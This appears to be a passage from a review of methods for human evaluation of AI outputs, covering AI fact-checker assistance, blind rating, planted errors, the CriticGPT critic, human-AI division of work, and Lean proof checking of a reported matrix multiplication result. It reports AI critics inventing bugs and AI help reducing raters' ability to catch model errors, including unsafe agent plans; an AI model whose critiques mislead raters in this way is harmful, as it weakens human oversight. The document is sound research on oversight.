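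In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work to show raters. The raters judged single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, and the main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had the lowest confidence. When the fact-checker's verdict was correct, raters who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than raters without help (64.0% and 61.5%). Also showing raters its reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy to 86% when the verdict was correct, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

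In a later round, quotations no longer made a reliable difference. Raters from the same pool had more practice by then, and their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them everything, including the verdict and its confidence, made them less accurate.

### Specific questions

A specific question directs evaluators' attention to one property of an answer, whereas one good impression can sway an overall verdict. In Jakesch's experiments, marks for nonsense and repetition identified authorship better than direct guesses did (58.8% against 51.7%). The evidence that specific questions help people judge correctness is weaker. Hosking's crowdworkers answered a separate question about each kind of error, yet missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

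Evaluators may need questions narrow enough to answer with one definite check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a study of AI-written code critiques, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked raters separately whether a critique had found a particular known bug, left out a serious problem, or invented one. A single score would have hidden the difference between a critique that finds a serious bug but makes a false claim and one that makes only minor, accurate complaints. Raters also agreed with each other more when they had a description of the known bug.

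Narrow questions take more time and can miss problems that don't appear in any single sentence. For example, every statement in an answer about a medicine may be true, but the answer may still leave out a dangerous interaction. A list of questions therefore needs at least one about what is missing, especially since Park's participants found omissions the hardest errors to notice.

### Blind rating

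Blind rating stops evaluators from using their beliefs about a source. Haverals and Martin's experiment with swapped labels shows that such beliefs can affect judgments, at least of literature. Pride can affect them too. When McAleese's contractors rated critiques that included their own, they usually gave their own higher marks than independent raters did. In that study's main evaluation, nobody rated their own critiques or knew whether a person or a model had written the ones they rated.

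Hiding the source of an answer is easy, but it doesn't change how the answer looks. Voters on Chatbot Arena aren't told which model wrote each answer before they vote, and longer answers still have an advantage. A developer could have software rewrite every answer in the same style, but rewriting can introduce errors, as it did in the texts that Lebrun and colleagues used.

Blind rating also hides useful information. An evaluator who knows that a system often invents references can check the references first. One compromise is to record a blind rating, then reveal the source before the evaluator makes a final decision.

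### Planted errors

Evaluators seldom learn which answers they wrongly accepted. If developers planted known errors among ordinary answers, they could count the misses and tell evaluators about them. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

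The planted bugs were on average more severe and harder to spot than the ones ChatGPT produced by itself. Evaluators' results on planted errors may therefore poorly predict their results on natural ones, and practice with planted errors may teach them to look for the wrong things.

OpenAI used the planted bugs to measure reviewers and train a critic, but didn't test whether giving reviewers feedback on the bugs improved their reviewing. The closest evidence comes from the confident students in Jones's study. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong assistant changed their minds less than half as often. But the feedback may only have taught them to distrust that assistant, not to find errors in an argument.

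Evaluators who get feedback only on planted errors could become suspicious of everything, so developers should also plant correct answers that look odd and tell evaluators when they wrongly reject one. Measuring one evaluator's performance takes many answers. If an evaluator catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%. If one answer in 20 contains a planted error, the evaluator has to judge 400 answers for even that rough an estimate.

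### AI critics

An AI critic points out possible faults so that the evaluator doesn't have to find them alone. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, attached comments to quoted parts of an answer. It found many more planted bugs than the paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

It also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic objected to such an answer, a second person who saw the objection agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of supposedly flawless answers that much only 6% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to, and some objections may have convinced people of faults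 that weren't there.

CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues could make it list more or fewer problems, and longer lists contained more real bugs and more false ones. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. The researchers didn't know which balance of real and false bugs would be best for training, and didn't test whether the critiques led to a better model.

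Scientific reviewing has the same problem. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), people who gave feedback on AI reviews at a 2026 conference praised the reviews' suggestions for revision but also reported factual errors and misreadings. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) therefore proposes judging a review by the major problems it misses and the serious allegations it should have dropped.

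Newer models haven't removed the risk of over-reliance. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception or deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They tested two kinds of help that went further than criticism. In one, Claude Sonnet offered three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. This is how the help changed the accuracy of three raters' combined verdict:

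| Kind of help | All tasks | Tasks the model alone got right | Tasks the model alone got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall scores barely changed, but raters corrected the models' errors much less often. They recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. On one set of tasks, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused these changes.

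Developers can also let an AI decide the cases it is sure about and give people the rest. In Jain's study, this was right 89.3% of the time, or 91.3% when the people also had quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best rule for each combination, dividing the work averaged 0.3 points worse than using only the people or only the AI, whichever did better. Dividing the work helps only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

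### Checks that ignore appearance

A computer can sometimes check an answer regardless of how it reads. For example, running a program shows whether it gives the right output for a particular input. But this tests only the inputs that somebody tries, which is how wrong programs got past the evaluators in Wen's study.

A formal proof covers every case in the statement it proves. A human or AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a checking program accepts it only if each step follows from earlier steps or from the basic axioms, regardless of how confident the wording is.

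This kind of check is especially useful when an answer contradicts what experts expect, as one did in November 2026. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n^ω arithmetic operations when n is large, and researchers had long wanted to know the smallest possible exponent ω. The method taught in schools has an exponent of 3. No method can get below 2, because the result has n² entries. Many researchers expected the answer to be exactly 2, and *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) described opinions about it as ultimately based on "a sense of how the world should be".

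*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page paper that OpenAI released on 24 November, with an AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices would then take about 5.6 million operations, compared with one million if the exponent were 2 and a billion with the school method. An expert who trusted the old expectation that the exponent is 2 could have dismissed 9/4 as a mistake.

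Part of the paper, including the result about the exponent, has a Lean proof, which anyone with the right software can check instead. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the proof and ran its 95,910 declarations, such as definitions and theorems, through two separate checking programs, which both accepted it. Such a check doesn't explain why a result is true, so people still write explanations, such as *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026), which covers the faster method.

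People also have to confirm the formal statement means what they think it means. OpenAI's paper includes a second result about testing whether all the items in a list are different. The Lean version covered one kind of computing network but not general logic circuits, so Go Check Yourself proved the connection between the two separately. Someone who knew only that "the proof passed" could have assumed it covered both.

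### Outputs without such a check

Many answers are true or false, but a proof checker can't verify them. To check a claim about history or medicine, someone has to find evidence and judge how good it is. There may be no way to check a forecast until the outcome is known. Software can compare each sentence of a summary with the original, but whether the summary leaves out something important depends on what the reader needs it for.

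Other outputs can't be checked against an agreed right answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements as examples, and point out that over-reliance is harder to detect in these cases. If someone accepts a chatbot's advice to leave a job, researchers can't simply count that as a mistake, because they may not agree that the advice was wrong.

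A computer may still be able to check parts of such advice, like the effect on the person's pension. Checking the calculation is worthwhile, but a correct result may also make the rest of the advice look more reliable than it is.
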